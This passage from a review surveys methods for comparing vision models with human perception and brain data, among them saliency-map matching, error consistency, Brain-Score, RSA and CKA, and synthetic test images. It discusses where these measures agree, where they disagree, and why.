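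Fel and colleagues then trained networks to match the human maps. Their method, the neural harmonizer, adds a second term to the usual penalty for wrong labels:

λ Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(M))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(H))⁺‖

M is the network's saliency map and H is the human one. Pᵢ shrinks a map to one of several sizes, and z puts both maps on a common scale. The plus sign keeps only the values above average, so the network can rank unimportant pixels differently from people. The constant λ sets how much matching the human map counts relative to predicting the correct label.

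This training raised a vision transformer's match with people from 28.7% to 72.6% of the human level, and its ImageNet accuracy by about 4%. The higher match is unsurprising because the researchers scored the network on the same kind of map they had trained it to produce.

A separate experiment tested whether the network also used the marked features as people do. The researchers revealed between 1% and 100% of the most important pixels in 200 pictures, and 199 people had 550 ms to decide whether each showed an animal. The ordinary transformer needed more pixels than people did to perform comparably. As more pixels appeared, the harmonized transformer improved at a rate closer to people's, although nobody had trained it to do so.

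In their later analysis of hundreds of networks, Linsley and colleagues again found that the match with ClickMe maps declined among the most accurate ones. The best match came from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which accounted for about half of the variation in the human maps. They also report that harmonized networks are more human-like in their sensitivity to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image that make a network fail. As described earlier, these networks also predict brain activity better.

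Some recent training methods no longer need human maps. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) trains a classifier with a second component that generates a mask of the relevant pixels for each image. The generated masks worked better than fixed masks from an image-segmentation program, but even masks based only on pixel brightness improved performance over training without masks. Higher accuracy after such training is therefore weak evidence that the model classifies images for the same reasons people do.

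### The right place for the wrong reason

Even perfect overlap would not show what a model detects inside the region. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model that recognizes apples only by their red color. All the important pixels are on the apple, but the model would presumably fail on a green one. Similarly, overlap cannot show whether a model recognizes an elephant by its skin texture or its shape, because the skin lies inside the outline. Bang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting explanation alignment together with accuracy, but accuracy reveals the apple model's reliance on color only if the test includes green apples.

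With ordinary photographs, a mistake that a model shares with people doesn't show what caused it. Researchers can identify the feature behind a decision from the model's answers alone if they build images for that purpose, but they have to think of the feature first. The cue-conflict images described earlier, for example, were built to separate texture from shape.

The distance between two representations also doesn't show which image features produced it. A network may place a wolf close to a husky because of their ears, their fur or the snow behind them, and the distance can be the same in each case. *Explaining Human Comparisons using Alignment-Importance Heatmaps* (2024) tries to identify the features in a late network layer that matter most to the match with human similarity judgments, and displays where they occur in the image. These locations again depend on a method for estimating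 importance, whereas comparisons of representations or errors use activations or answers directly.

| | Representations | Errors | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human data needed | Similarity judgments or brain recordings | Labels for images, including enough wrong ones | Marked regions or importance maps |
| Access to the model | Activations, or odd-one-out choices if the model is closed | Answers only | Usually activations or gradients; some methods need only confidences for altered images |
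| What it can detect | Objects that the model groups differently from people, even if it labels them correctly | Images that are hard for one but not the other, and different wrong labels | Reliance on something outside the marked region, even when the answer is correct |
| What it misses | Which image feature makes two objects similar, and whether the model uses it to decide | Different strategies that give the same answers, and the cause of a mistake | Which property inside the region matters, cues such as blur, and faults in the saliency map |

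## Do the different measures rank models the same way?

Different measures often rank the same models differently, and the top model on one can be unremarkable on another. An early case was CORnet-S, a compact network whose designers modeled it on the brain's ventral stream. It is recurrent, meaning it feeds some of its activity back through the same layers instead of processing an image in a single pass. The designers tested hundreds of architectures on Brain-Score while developing it, and it had the highest score of any network when they published it in 2019.

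Geirhos and colleagues then examined CORnet-S's mistakes on cue-conflict images. Its error consistency (kappa) with people averaged .066, no better than the .068 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and far below the .331 between people. Any two people agreed with each other more than CORnet-S agreed with any person. The kappa between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 was .711.

The kappa of .066 is not as low as it seems, because the maximum possible was only about .12. Both networks identified the shape correctly on just 18% of the images, while people averaged 78%. The maximum is the same for both networks, so comparing them is still fair, and CORnet-S's better Brain-Score did not come with higher error consistency with people. Line drawings and silhouettes gave a similar result. Across the ordinary networks in the study, error consistency was at most weakly related to any of the six Brain-Score measures.

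CORnet-S is only one network, and its designers used Brain-Score to choose it, so a high Brain-Score doesn't guarantee that it will score well on other tests. To learn whether the measures disagree in general, researchers need to compare many models.

### Comparisons between machines

The best evidence that the measures are related comes from Xu and colleagues' 2025 paper, which compared every pair of networks on the similarity of their representations (CKA) and of their errors (error consistency). On all 17 collections of images and videos, pairs with more similar representations also tended to make more similar errors, with rank correlations of .49 to .83. Error consistency also correlated with the similarity of the two models' confidences, at .53 to .93.

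Misclassification agreement usually correlated with CKA too, but the correlation fell to .08 on a set of images used to test the effect of color. Models labeled 98% of those images correctly, which left very few joint errors to compare.

All these correlations come from pairs of models, because the researchers had no internal representations from people. The same relation may not hold between people and models. VGG-16 and VGG-19 have nearly the same design and learned from the same photographs, so they should be alike both internally and in their mistakes. A VGG network and a large transformer should be less alike in both respects. Much of the correlation may come from including both kinds of pairs, but no model is as similar to a person as VGG-16 is to VGG-19.

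The relation between two measures can change sign depending on how researchers group the images. Error consistency and misclassification agreement were positively correlated within each of the 17 collections, though only barely on the color set. When Xu and colleagues pooled the distorted collections, the correlation became −.23, and pooling the three undistorted ones gave −.29. Image difficulty affects the two measures in opposite ways, so differences between collections hid the positive relation within each one.

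### Comparisons with people

*How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) compares how 69 tests involving people or monkeys, mostly from Brain-Score, rank the same 80 models. The average correlation between the rankings from each pair of tests was .198, and some correlations were negative. Behavioral tests agreed well with one another, especially when they used the same dataset.

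For 42 of the models, the comparison also included odd-one-out accuracy and overlap with the ClickMe maps of important image regions. Odd-one-out accuracy was more closely related to how well models predicted V1 activity than to other behavioral scores or to how well they predicted IT activity. ClickMe overlap wasn't significantly related to any of the other measures.

These 42 models are a poor sample for this purpose. All are convolutional networks, and 25 come from three families, including 13 versions of one small network called MobileNetV2. When models barely differ, small errors can reorder them. The researchers also set a strict significance threshold, so a correlation among 42 models had to reach about .5 to pass. The link with V1 is surprising, because people's odd-one-out choices depend largely on what the objects are, while V1 responds to edges. That link may be due more to which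 networks happened to be available than to human vision.

Demircan and colleagues used a more varied set of models. For each model, they compared its scores on other measures with how well it accounted for people's choices in the study's two learning tasks.

| Measure of similarity to people | Rank correlation with fit to human learning |
|---|---|
| THINGS odd-one-out accuracy, fitted | .61 |
| THINGS odd-one-out accuracy, original distances | .54 |
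| Similarity ratings from Peterson and colleagues | .35 |
| Choices based on fine visual similarity | none found |
| Overlap with ClickMe maps | −.48 |

Of the four similarity comparisons, only the two based on THINGS gave results similar to those of the learning tasks. This agreement is the least surprising in the table, because the learning tasks used THINGS photographs and took their correct answers from a model of the odd-one-out choices. Even with this overlap, the correlations are moderate.

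The negative correlation with ClickMe is harder to explain. Demircan and colleagues suggest that attending to the same pixels as people may conflict with organizing whole images by meaning as people do. The saliency maps could also be responsible, since many of the CLIP models that did best on the learning tasks are transformers, and gradient maps are less reliable for transformers.

If all the measures captured one property, training a model to do better on one should also improve its score on the others. Demircan and colleagues tested this with three kinds of model that other researchers had trained to be more human-like: harmonized networks, which learned from ClickMe maps; DreamSim; and gLocal models, whose representations had been adjusted to fit THINGS choices while keeping their local structure. Compared with similar models without the extra training, harmonization and gLocal improved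 the fit to human learning for only some models, and DreamSim made it worse. But training on human-marked regions did improve predictions of brain activity in the work by Linsley and colleagues described earlier, so gains on one measure sometimes carry over to another.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* tests which measures predict how easily people can understand a model's features. The researchers split the activity of six vision transformers into thousands of features. Participants saw images that strongly activated a feature, then either clicked where they expected it to respond in a new image or described it in words. Models whose representations better matched people's similarity judgments from THINGS had features that people located more accurately (a correlation of .84). Similarity to people on fine visual distinctions didn't predict this (−.41 on one dataset and .20 on another), and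 neither did overlap with the regions people attend to (.14).

But with only six models, a correlation of .14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.8 to .8. The study therefore can't show that overlap with attended regions is unrelated to interpretability, or even that it predicts interpretability less well than broad similarity does. A second dataset of broad similarity judgments gave a correlation of .71, which wasn't statistically significant.

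Tests of behavior can also disagree with each other. Athreya and Malladi gave their 45 models three tasks besides the silhouettes: picking the odd color out of three, picking the odd object out of three, and counting the groups of colored points in a chart. Correlations between the rankings on different tasks ranged from .15 to .62. Among the 15 models that produce representations instead of text, DINOv2 best matched people's choices of the odd color but was only average on objects, while CLIP was best on objects and unremarkable on colors. The researchers had no individual human answers for the counting task, so they scored the models against the true count. Correlations that involve counting therefore mix similarity to people with accuracy at counting.

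### Different properties or faulty measures?

Ahlert and colleagues conclude that if all the measures are sound, similarity to human perception probably has several dimensions. Low correlations between the measures could also mean that some are noisy or don't measure similarity to people at all.

Noise lowers a correlation in a predictable way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

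Here r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, meaning how closely each measure's results would match the original ones if researchers repeated it with new images and participants. If both reliabilities are .8, an observed correlation of .20 implies a true correlation of .25, so the measures capture mostly different things. If both are .2, two measures of exactly the same property would also have an observed correlation of .20.

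Some of the behavioral measures seem reliable enough to rule out the second case. The ranking of models by error consistency stayed largely the same when Klein and colleagues resampled the data, and odd-one-out accuracy can draw on millions of human choices. The opposite strengths of DINOv2 and CLIP also plausibly reflect a real difference, since CLIP learns from captions, which mostly describe what is in a picture. For behavior, then, the better explanation is that people's similarity judgments, errors and learning depend on partly different properties of images.

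How well the measures agree depends on which models are compared, as well as on how reliable the measures are. *Sparks of Explainability* reports that scores based on ClickMe, Clicktionary and a timed recognition experiment agreed less when the comparison left out harmonized networks. It interprets the higher agreement when those networks were included as a sign that harmonization brought the networks' strategies closer to people's in general. But a few models that score high on every measure will raise almost any correlation between the measures, even if the measures rank the other models differently.

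Measures can also agree because of how they are defined. Geirhos and colleagues found that kappa with people on cue-conflict images rose from .068 to .195 as a network's preference for shape rose from 21% to 81%. A network with a stronger preference for shape is also more accurate on these images, so the maximum kappa it can reach is higher.

There is more reason to doubt the brain measures. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (*Only Brains Align with Brains*, 2026) compared 47 models with fMRI from ten people who watched short videos. They treated a model as tied with the leader if its average score fell within the leader's 95% interval, which they estimated by resampling the ten people. Several quite different models tied for the lead in most brain regions. The order of tied models is close to arbitrary, so we can't expect it to match their order on another measure.

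When the researchers fitted a linear map, the best models also predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did. With RSA, there was no sign that the models had reached this human level. Both methods ranked the V-JEPA 2 family, which learns from video without labels, highest.

To separate the tied models, Höfling and colleagues measured how well each model layer matched every visual region, not just its best one. They compared this profile of scores with the profile they got by replacing the model with the same region in another person's brain. These brain-to-brain profiles were very stable from person to person, but even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them, and models that had tied on the usual score differed sharply.

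*Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) reports that a trained network and one with random weights sometimes predicted fMRI responses about equally well but recovered different parts of the response pattern. The two would seem equally brain-like if judged only by a single accuracy score.

Measures can give different results even when applied to the same models and recordings. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) compares recurrent networks with electrode recordings from monkeys. Which networks were closest to the recordings depended on the similarity formula, and so did whether the networks were closer than altered copies of the recordings. Only the formula changed, so these differences can't come from measuring different parts of vision.

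The explanation measures are the hardest to interpret. ClickMe overlap depends heavily on the saliency method, so researchers can't infer much about human vision from its lack of agreement with other measures until they repeat the comparison with several saliency methods.

### A single combined score

Averaging several measures reduces noise when they capture the same property. It is harder to justify when they capture different properties, because the weights then reflect a judgment about which kinds of similarity matter most. Including an invalid measure adds its errors to the average.

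Equal weights also don't guarantee equal influence. Four of the five tests in the average described earlier were neural, but the Brain-Score leaderboard that Ahlert and colleagues analyzed averaged one neural and one behavioral score. Even so, the behavioral score accounted for 95% of the variation in the overall score, and the neural score for only 33%. These figures add up to more than 100% because the two scores are correlated. The two models with the highest overall scores ranked only 71st and 75th on the neural score.

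This happens because behavioral scores vary more across models than neural scores do. Suppose neural scores run from .40 to .50 and behavioral scores from .20 to .60. A model with the best neural score and a middling behavioral one averages .45, while a model with the worst neural score and the best behavioral one averages .50.

Ahlert and colleagues tried two alternatives. The first rescales every measure to have the same average and spread before averaging. The resulting ranking correlated at .92 with the original, but a model's score changes whenever someone adds another model. The behavioral measures also still had the most influence, because a few models had extreme neural scores. The second alternative averages each model's ranks, which discards the size of the differences between models. The resulting ranking correlated at only .47 with the original. The researchers don't consider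 the changes in order "dramatic", but .47 is low for two summaries of the same results. A study relating brain-likeness to another quantity could reach a different conclusion depending on which summary it used.

A combined score can be very stable even if the tests in it measure different things. By a standard formula from psychological testing, an average of 69 scores that correlate at .198 with one another should correlate at about .94 with an average of 69 new scores of the same kind, mostly because so many scores are averaged. If many of the tests use the same images, the average will largely reflect those images.

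*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) recommends using several complementary measures and testing whether a model is as similar to a brain as other brains are. Researchers can apply that standard to each measure separately, so a good score on one can't make up for a poor score on another. Höfling and colleagues add that the right test depends on the purpose. A high prediction score may be enough if the goal is only to predict neural responses, but showing that a model computes as the visual cortex does takes stronger evidence, such as matching profiles across brain regions.

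## Can a model score high and still work differently from a person?

A model can score high on similarity to people and still work differently from them, because the score reflects only how well two sets of measurements agree. Researchers who infer similar processing from a high score make four assumptions, any of which can be false: that both systems respond to the same features of the images, that the best-scoring model is the one most like people, that the similarity index tracks what the systems compute, and that similar distances between images mean similar internal organization.

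### Different features, similar distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the distances between images, not the features that produce those distances. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) illustrate the problem with this using balloons, light bulbs and dogs. Balloons and light bulbs are both shiny and have similar shapes, while dogs differ from them in both respects. A system that responds only to shininess and one that responds only to shape would therefore produce similar tables of distances. The researchers call this a "mimic effect".

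Researchers showed this in real networks by adding a single pixel to each training photograph in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The pixel's position indicated the image's class. VGG-16 networks trained on these images relied entirely on the pixel, classifying new images perfectly when it was present and performing near chance when it was absent. An ordinary VGG-16 did not use the pixel.

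In one version, the researchers arranged the ten pixel positions so that classes the ordinary network placed far apart also had pixels far apart. On images with the pixel, the RSA score between this network and the ordinary one was about as high as between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the positions were unrelated to the ordinary network's distances.

Dujmović and colleagues took the same approach with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. They trained networks on the pictures the macaques had seen, adding to each a small patch that gave away its category. With suitably placed patches, a network that could recognize nothing without them matched the recordings as well as networks trained on ImageNet and then on the unaltered pictures.

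This match was partly artificial. The monkeys had seen the pictures without patches, and the researchers had used the recordings to decide where to put the patches. The network's score also dropped on the original pictures, so anyone who suspected that it relied on the patches could have checked by removing them. With natural photographs, nobody knows which cue to remove. Dujmović and colleagues add that ordinary image sets may produce such matches without anyone arranging them. Dogs and cats resemble each other in color, texture and shape, and differ from airplanes in all three, so tables of distances based on any of these features will tend to agree. In the earlier four-image example, a broad split between animals and vehicles had the same effect.

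A second problem, which they call a "modulation effect", is that the score for the same two systems can depend on which images are used. They showed this with two mathematical systems, one based on straight-line distances between objects' features and the other on angles. The two gave highly correlated tables for a set of birds and bicycles, but not for a set of dogs and airplanes.

In the speech study described earlier, Khaous and Wisniewski found a similar dependence on the choice of vowels. They conclude that what researchers compare matters more than which index they use. Their results support this better for the size of the gap between models than for their ranking. Rankings of 27 representations correlated at .93 between two random selections of fourteen vowels, though the correlation fell to .54 with only five vowels. The rankings from RSA, centered kernel alignment (CKA) and Procrustes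 distance also correlated highly (.94 to .97), but part of that agreement came from easy distinctions between trained and untrained networks.

The only test with images concerned the choice of layer and used computer-generated pictures whose underlying structure was known exactly. When the comparison used layers at the same relative depth instead of each network's best layer, raw pixels matched that structure better than any of three trained vision models did. This shows that the choice of layer can matter a great deal, but it doesn't test whether, in vision, the choice of images matters more than the choice of index.

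### The dispute over benchmarks

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) discuss confounds of this kind in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, as part of a broader criticism of how researchers compare networks with people. They distinguish prediction-based experiments, which measure how well a model predicts responses to a varied set of images, from controlled experiments, which change one property of the images to test a hypothesis. A digital clock predicts the time on a mechanical clock perfectly, though the two share no mechanism. Good predictions therefore can't establish a shared mechanism, and Bowers and colleagues argue that doing so requires controlled experiments.

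Brain-Score, the public leaderboard described earlier, uses some data from controlled experiments but averages over the conditions. For example, its pictures for inferior temporal cortex systematically vary objects' size, position and orientation, but each model gets a single score for all of them. That score can't show whether a model handles rotation as a monkey does. It also can't show whether a model recognizes objects by shape or by texture. The two usually go together in photographs, so a network's texture features could predict the activity of neurons that respond to shape.

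Bowers and colleagues also question how reliable the brain scores were in 2022. Five studies tested predictions of inferior temporal cortex, but they used only three monkeys and two very similar sets of images. Models' scores on the leaderboard's two tests of V1 correlated at only .42. One small network ranked in the top ten on the first test (.783) but outside the top 110 on the second (.245). Bowers and colleagues cite a separate study in which Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam found no high RSA scores between any network layer and human visual cortex when people viewed unfamiliar objects.

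*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a blog post on the philosophy of statistics, bases the objection on the idea that evidence supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed the test if it were false. By this standard, a high benchmark score is weak evidence of human-like processing if networks that rely on shortcuts can also get one.

The article drew more than twenty commentaries. Many commentators agreed that current networks fail to reproduce much of what psychologists know about vision, but they disagreed about what to do next. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, argue that the mismatch is growing as networks become larger and more accurate, and propose training networks differently to reduce it. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not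 a single hypothesis but a language*, defend networks as a way to express many different hypotheses about the brain. On this view, one network's failure is evidence against its design or training, but not against the general approach.

Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) value networks as a general framework that can cover both individual psychological findings and the wider system they belong to. *Let's move forward* (2023), a reply on behalf of Brain-Score, objects that the critics offer no better models and would split the field into separate models for different phenomena. It proposes adding more comparisons to the leaderboard.

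In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues reply to commentators and say they do not want to abandon neural networks. Improving existing networks is the first of four research programs they recommend. But they reject several commentators' demand that any serious model of vision be able to process photographs. Some older models that handle only line drawings explain findings that current networks don't, such as people's sensitivity to how the parts of an object are arranged.

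None of these replies removes the problem of confounds. Adding more tests to Brain-Score would help if researchers reported each controlled comparison separately, but averaging the results could hide a failure on one of them. The critics have shown that a high score can come from a shortcut, but they haven't shown that the leading models' scores do.

### Recovering a known model

Nobody knows exactly how human vision works, so nobody can check directly whether the best-scoring model is the closest to it. Avitan and Golan (2025) therefore ran the check on simulated data in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*. They replaced the human participants with a known network and tested whether the usual analysis would identify it.

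For each of twenty vision networks, they fitted a linear transformation to 4.5 million human odd-one-out choices from THINGS, much as Muttenthaler and colleagues had done. They then adjusted the randomness of each network's answers so that the answers varied as much as people's do.

The researchers used one fitted network at a time to generate artificial choices. They then fitted all twenty networks, including the generator, to these choices, starting again from each network's original features. They tested the networks on triplets of new images and counted a success when the generator predicted the choices best. They repeated this 600 times for each amount of data. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time.

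| What the analysis had to identify | Simulated choices for fitting | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Network, out of 20 | a few thousand | below 20% |
| Network, out of 20 | 100,000 | below 50% |
| Network, out of 20 | 4.2 million | below 80% |
| Network, out of 30 | 4.2 million | about 70% |
| Type of training (labels, images alone, or images with text) | 4.2 million | 73.7% |
| Convolutional network or transformer | 4.2 million | 70.3% |

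The errors were systematic. A ResNet-50 version of CLIP often predicted the data best when another network had generated them. For four of the twenty networks, an average of more than one competitor predicted the network's choices better than the network itself did. Giving every network the same number of features, and therefore of weights, didn't help.

Fitting causes this partly by making the networks more alike. It moved every network's distances between images toward the human pattern, and the networks that moved furthest were the hardest to identify afterwards. Networks whose fitted features varied in many independent directions were also harder to identify. Restricting the fit made the right network easier to identify, but all the networks then predicted human choices less well.

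These results make small differences between fitted scores hard to interpret. In the human data, Avitan and Golan found that several networks came close to the maximum after the most flexible fitting, and no single one was significantly better than the rest. Large differences are safer to interpret, as are comparisons of original distances, which involve no fitting. The exact success rates depend on the twenty networks chosen and on the odd-one-out task. Avitan and Golan warn that the rates may be quite different for brain recordings, which provide many continuous measurements instead of one choice per trial.

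Fixed comparisons have done better in some tests of this kind. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) tested statistical methods for RSA on simulated and resampled data where the right answer was known, and found that their conclusions were valid. Avitan and Golan note that this work used RSA, without fitting, to tell real brain areas apart in realistically noisy data.

All these tests included the correct network among the candidates, but a comparison with people cannot, because no candidate network is a human visual system. Avitan and Golan describe a 2023 study in which Han, Poggio and Cheung removed the correct network and tested whether CKA would still give higher scores to networks of the same family. CKA did not distinguish convolutional networks from transformers well, even though the data contained no noise. A high rank may therefore be weak evidence of which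 kind of design is closest to the brain.

### What moves an index

Khaous and Wisniewski cite work by Davari and colleagues showing that CKA, a similarity index, can take almost any value without a material change in what a network computes.

CKA between two networks can fall even when their outputs stay the same. Suppose two identical networks have a layer with a single unit. Over 99 images, its activations average 0 with a variance of 1, and for the hundredth image the activation is 0. CKA between the networks is 1. If the hundredth activation is raised to 30 in only one network, CKA falls to .10. But if the next layer responds only to whether the activation is above −0.1, every output stays the same.

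Conversely, if the two units are completely unrelated over 99 images but both reach 30 on the hundredth, CKA is .81. CKA squares the activations, so one extreme image can outweigh all the others. RSA with Spearman's correlation is less vulnerable because it uses ranks, and the extreme image appears in only 99 of the 4,950 pairs.

RSA has a related weakness when some features take up more of a representation than others. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compared small networks, each trained to report two features of its input, some easier to compute than others. Networks trained on the same two features should have had the most similar representations, followed by those that shared one feature. The RSA scores differed substantially from this pattern because the networks represented some features more strongly than others,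 even though each had learned to report both of its features.

The choice of similarity measure also matters. *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024), a philosophical paper, argues that different measures match different mechanisms in the network and the brain, and that RSA provides no way to decide which of these mechanisms matters for recognizing objects.

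Gröger and colleagues examined two other influences on these scores, the number of units in a layer and the number of layers. Wide layers raise some scores even for unrelated representations. Having more layers can also raise scores when researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, because more comparisons make a high score by chance more likely.

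Their correction shuffles the images in one system, so that any real correspondence disappears, and recomputes the score many times. If the researchers reported the best of all the layer pairs, they take the best pair after every shuffle too. The score that only 5% of shuffles exceed becomes the threshold τ, and the corrected score is

(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the observed score is below τ. With a threshold of .50, for example, a raw CKA of .60 becomes .20.

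The researchers applied this correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images with captions. Earlier work had reported that the two kinds of model become more alike as they improve. With the correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from .86 to .45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from .89 to .39.

Another measure hardly changed. It counts how many of each image's ten most similar images are the same in both systems. Two unrelated systems would share only about 1% of these neighbors, however wide their layers are. The measure's correlation with the language model's ability stayed near .85. More capable models thus had more neighbors in common, but there was little evidence that the overall arrangement of images, or even the exact distances between neighbors, became more similar.

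Gröger and colleagues did not use human data, so their result can't show whether people and vision models agree more about which images are neighbors than about overall structure. It does show that models can become more similar locally while it remains doubtful that the same models become more similar globally. The width of the layers and the search for the best layer can also influence studies of human similarity. Mehta and Bonner chose a layer on one group of images and scored it on another, which deals with the search but not with the width.

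### Similar distances, different units

Even if the images, the fitting and the index are all sound, two networks could have the same distances between images but encode the images differently in their individual units. One network might have units that each respond to a single digit, while another might represent every digit with units that each respond to several.

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained twenty ordinary networks and twenty specialist networks to recognize handwritten digits. For the specialists, they added a term to the training objective that makes the response patterns of units with the same preferred digit more similar. Both kinds were right about 98.5% of the time. The table compares ordinary networks with each other and with the specialists, and its last row gives the accuracy of each kind.

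| | Ordinary | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| RSA with ordinary networks | .958 | .961 |
| CKA with ordinary networks | .976 | .976 |
| Procrustes-based similarity to ordinary networks | .950 | .941 |
| Similarity of how the units are organized | .958 | .502 |
| Accuracy on strongly blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

The first three measures didn't distinguish the two kinds of network, but the fourth, which compares units by the images they respond to, separated them clearly. The specialist networks also relied on more distinct groups of units for different digits and did slightly worse on blurred digits.

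The usual measures generally ignore rotations, which can turn specialized units into mixed ones. Ignoring rotations is fine for testing whether two networks make the same information available to the next layer, but not for testing whether they use the same circuit. In this test, the two organizations produced a real but small difference in accuracy on blurred digits.

A high score can also depend on very few units. In recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex, Bertram and colleagues found that a well-chosen 5% of the neurons was enough to bring the static measures close to their maximum. The other 95% could have been organized quite differently with little effect on those scores. Bertram and colleagues recommend reporting how the units are organized in addition to RSA or CKA scores.

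*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found that as the similarity between two representations approached 1, they almost always supported nearly the same accuracy. Representations with low similarity often did too, so similar accuracy does not imply similar representations. Comparisons between models and people rarely score near 1, so the first finding seldom applies to them.

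### When hard tasks leave few solutions

An easy task, such as recognizing clean handwritten digits, can be solved in many ways. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that a hard task leaves far fewer solutions, so two systems that solve it are likely to resemble each other in detail. The name refers to this inverse relation between a task's difficulty and the variety of its solutions.

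They prove a version of this for two neural networks with similar layers. The networks are weakly aligned at a layer if a fixed set of weighted sums, plus constants, converts one network's activations into the other's for every image in the task. They are strongly aligned if their individual units correspond, except for order and scale. Bertram and colleagues' two kinds of network could be weakly aligned without being strongly aligned.

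Many networks replace a unit's negative values with zero, which puts a bend in its response at zero. The first theorem applies when weighted sums can convert one network's activations into the other's, both before this replacement and in the following layer. The units of the two networks must then match one to one. If one network's units were mixtures of the other's, their bends would fall in different places, and no weighted sum could convert one network's next layer into the other's.

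This argument applies only to units that the task actually uses. Such a unit must be above zero for some images and below zero for others, and the next layer must depend on it. Let *m* be the smallest number of used units with which a layer can solve the task to a given standard, and *d* the number of units in the layer. The theorem then guarantees that

share of matching units ≥ m / d

If a layer has 100 units and the task requires at least 80 of them, at least 80% must match. If the task requires only 10, only 10% are guaranteed to match, and the rest may differ. A "hard" task is therefore one with a large *m*, the minimum number of units required, and a "minimal" network is one with few units beyond that minimum.

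A second theorem shows that if two minimal networks that solve a hard task are weakly aligned at the last layer, they must also be weakly aligned at every earlier layer. The first theorem then implies that their units match. Yamins and Nayebi also prove approximate versions for networks whose activations can be converted into each other's only imperfectly. They conclude that the choice of similarity measure matters little when the task is hard enough, and that some convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable.

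The theorems give a good reason to take agreement on hard tasks more seriously than agreement on digits, but they don't yet justify doing so when comparing models with people. Agreement at the last layer means giving the same output for every image in the task, including the same wrong answers, and people and current models still fail on different images. Nobody has measured *m* for human object recognition. Large networks usually have many more units than they need, and real neurons don't follow the simple rules assumed in the proofs.

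Some findings from earlier sections also fit the theory poorly. Networks can recognize most ImageNet photographs from texture alone, while people rely on shape, so there are evidently at least two quite different ways to classify those photographs. Networks trained on only eight broad classes matched high-level visual cortex as well as those trained on a thousand. A defender could answer that ImageNet isn't hard enough, or that the number of classes is a poor measure of difficulty. Both answers are reasonable, but without an independent measure of difficulty, a defender could use them to explain away almost any contrary result.

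### Images built to separate models

Random photographs are a weak test of whether two systems work alike. *Gloss perception* points out that correlations between people's and models' responses to randomly chosen images tend to overestimate their similarity. Researchers can instead construct images on which different models must disagree, or images that a model treats as the same, to check whether people also see them as the same.

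Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte took the first approach in *Controversial stimuli* (2020). They adjusted the pixels of an image until two networks confidently gave it different labels, such as 3 and 7. At least one network's label must then differ from the label a person gives the image. They made these images for handwritten digits and for the ten object classes in CIFAR-10, and asked people how likely it was that each digit or object was present.

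Networks that were hard to distinguish on ordinary test images now differed clearly in how well they predicted people's judgments. The best ones had learned something about what images of each class look like, not only how to label them. For digits, the best network had a separate model of how each digit is drawn and chose the digit whose model best reproduced the image. For objects, the best network was trained both to classify images and to judge how probable an image is. No network fully explained the human judgments.

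This method compares the candidate models only with one another. If they all share a fault, such as the same reliance on texture, their responses may never differ because of it, and the images will then not reveal the fault.

The second approach avoids this because it tests one network at a time. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc, Mądry and McDermott recorded a natural image's activations in one layer of a network. They then adjusted a noise image until it produced nearly the same activations. From that layer onward, the network treats the two images as the same. The term "metamer" comes from color science, where metamers are physically different lights that look identical. If the network ignores only the differences that people ignore, people should recognize the new image as the same kind of thing.

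People could often recognize the images for early layers. The images for late layers were often completely unrecognizable to people, although the network still gave them the original label. This happened whether or not the networks were trained on labels, and it also happened with sounds in networks that process audio. Changes to the networks, including adversarial training, made the images easier for people to recognize, but people still didn't recognize them as well as the networks did.

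Other networks often failed to recognize these metamers too, especially the ones that people couldn't recognize. Each network had therefore learned to ignore some differences that people and other networks detect, even though the task didn't require it to. Networks that predicted brain activity better also didn't necessarily have more recognizable metamers, so a network can do well on the usual brain benchmarks and still treat a photograph and a meaningless pattern as the same.

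A failure on synthetic images of this kind counts against the claim that the network and people share a mechanism, since a shared mechanism should give similar results on unusual images too. It doesn't mean that the network will behave strangely on photographs, because the synthetic images are nothing like what people or networks normally see.

Later work has made the search for informative images more systematic. In 2025, Feather and colleagues described a way to find the small distortions of a photograph for which a set of models differ most in sensitivity. Models that place whole images at similar distances from one another may still react differently to slight changes in one image. Avitan and Golan similarly recommend choosing the odd-one-out triplets on which the candidate networks are expected to disagree most, because millions of randomly chosen triplets had not been enough to identify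 the right network reliably.

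## Does greater similarity to people make a model better or safer?

A model could work exactly as human vision does and still be a poor choice for a job. Researchers who make models more human-like usually hope that the models will perform better, that users will have good reason to trust them, or that their mistakes will be easier to accept. Each of these benefits needs its own evidence, because similarity to people is not the same as "alignment" in the AI safety sense. The evidence is strongest for performance, but the performance benefit depends on the training method and the task.

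### Correcting the broad structure of a representation

Standard training leaves much of a representation's layout unspecified. To label ImageNet photographs correctly, a network must separate tabby cats from every other class, but the objective doesn't require it to place tabbies closer to other cats than to raccoons. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) tested whether people's odd-one-out choices could supply these missing similarity relations.

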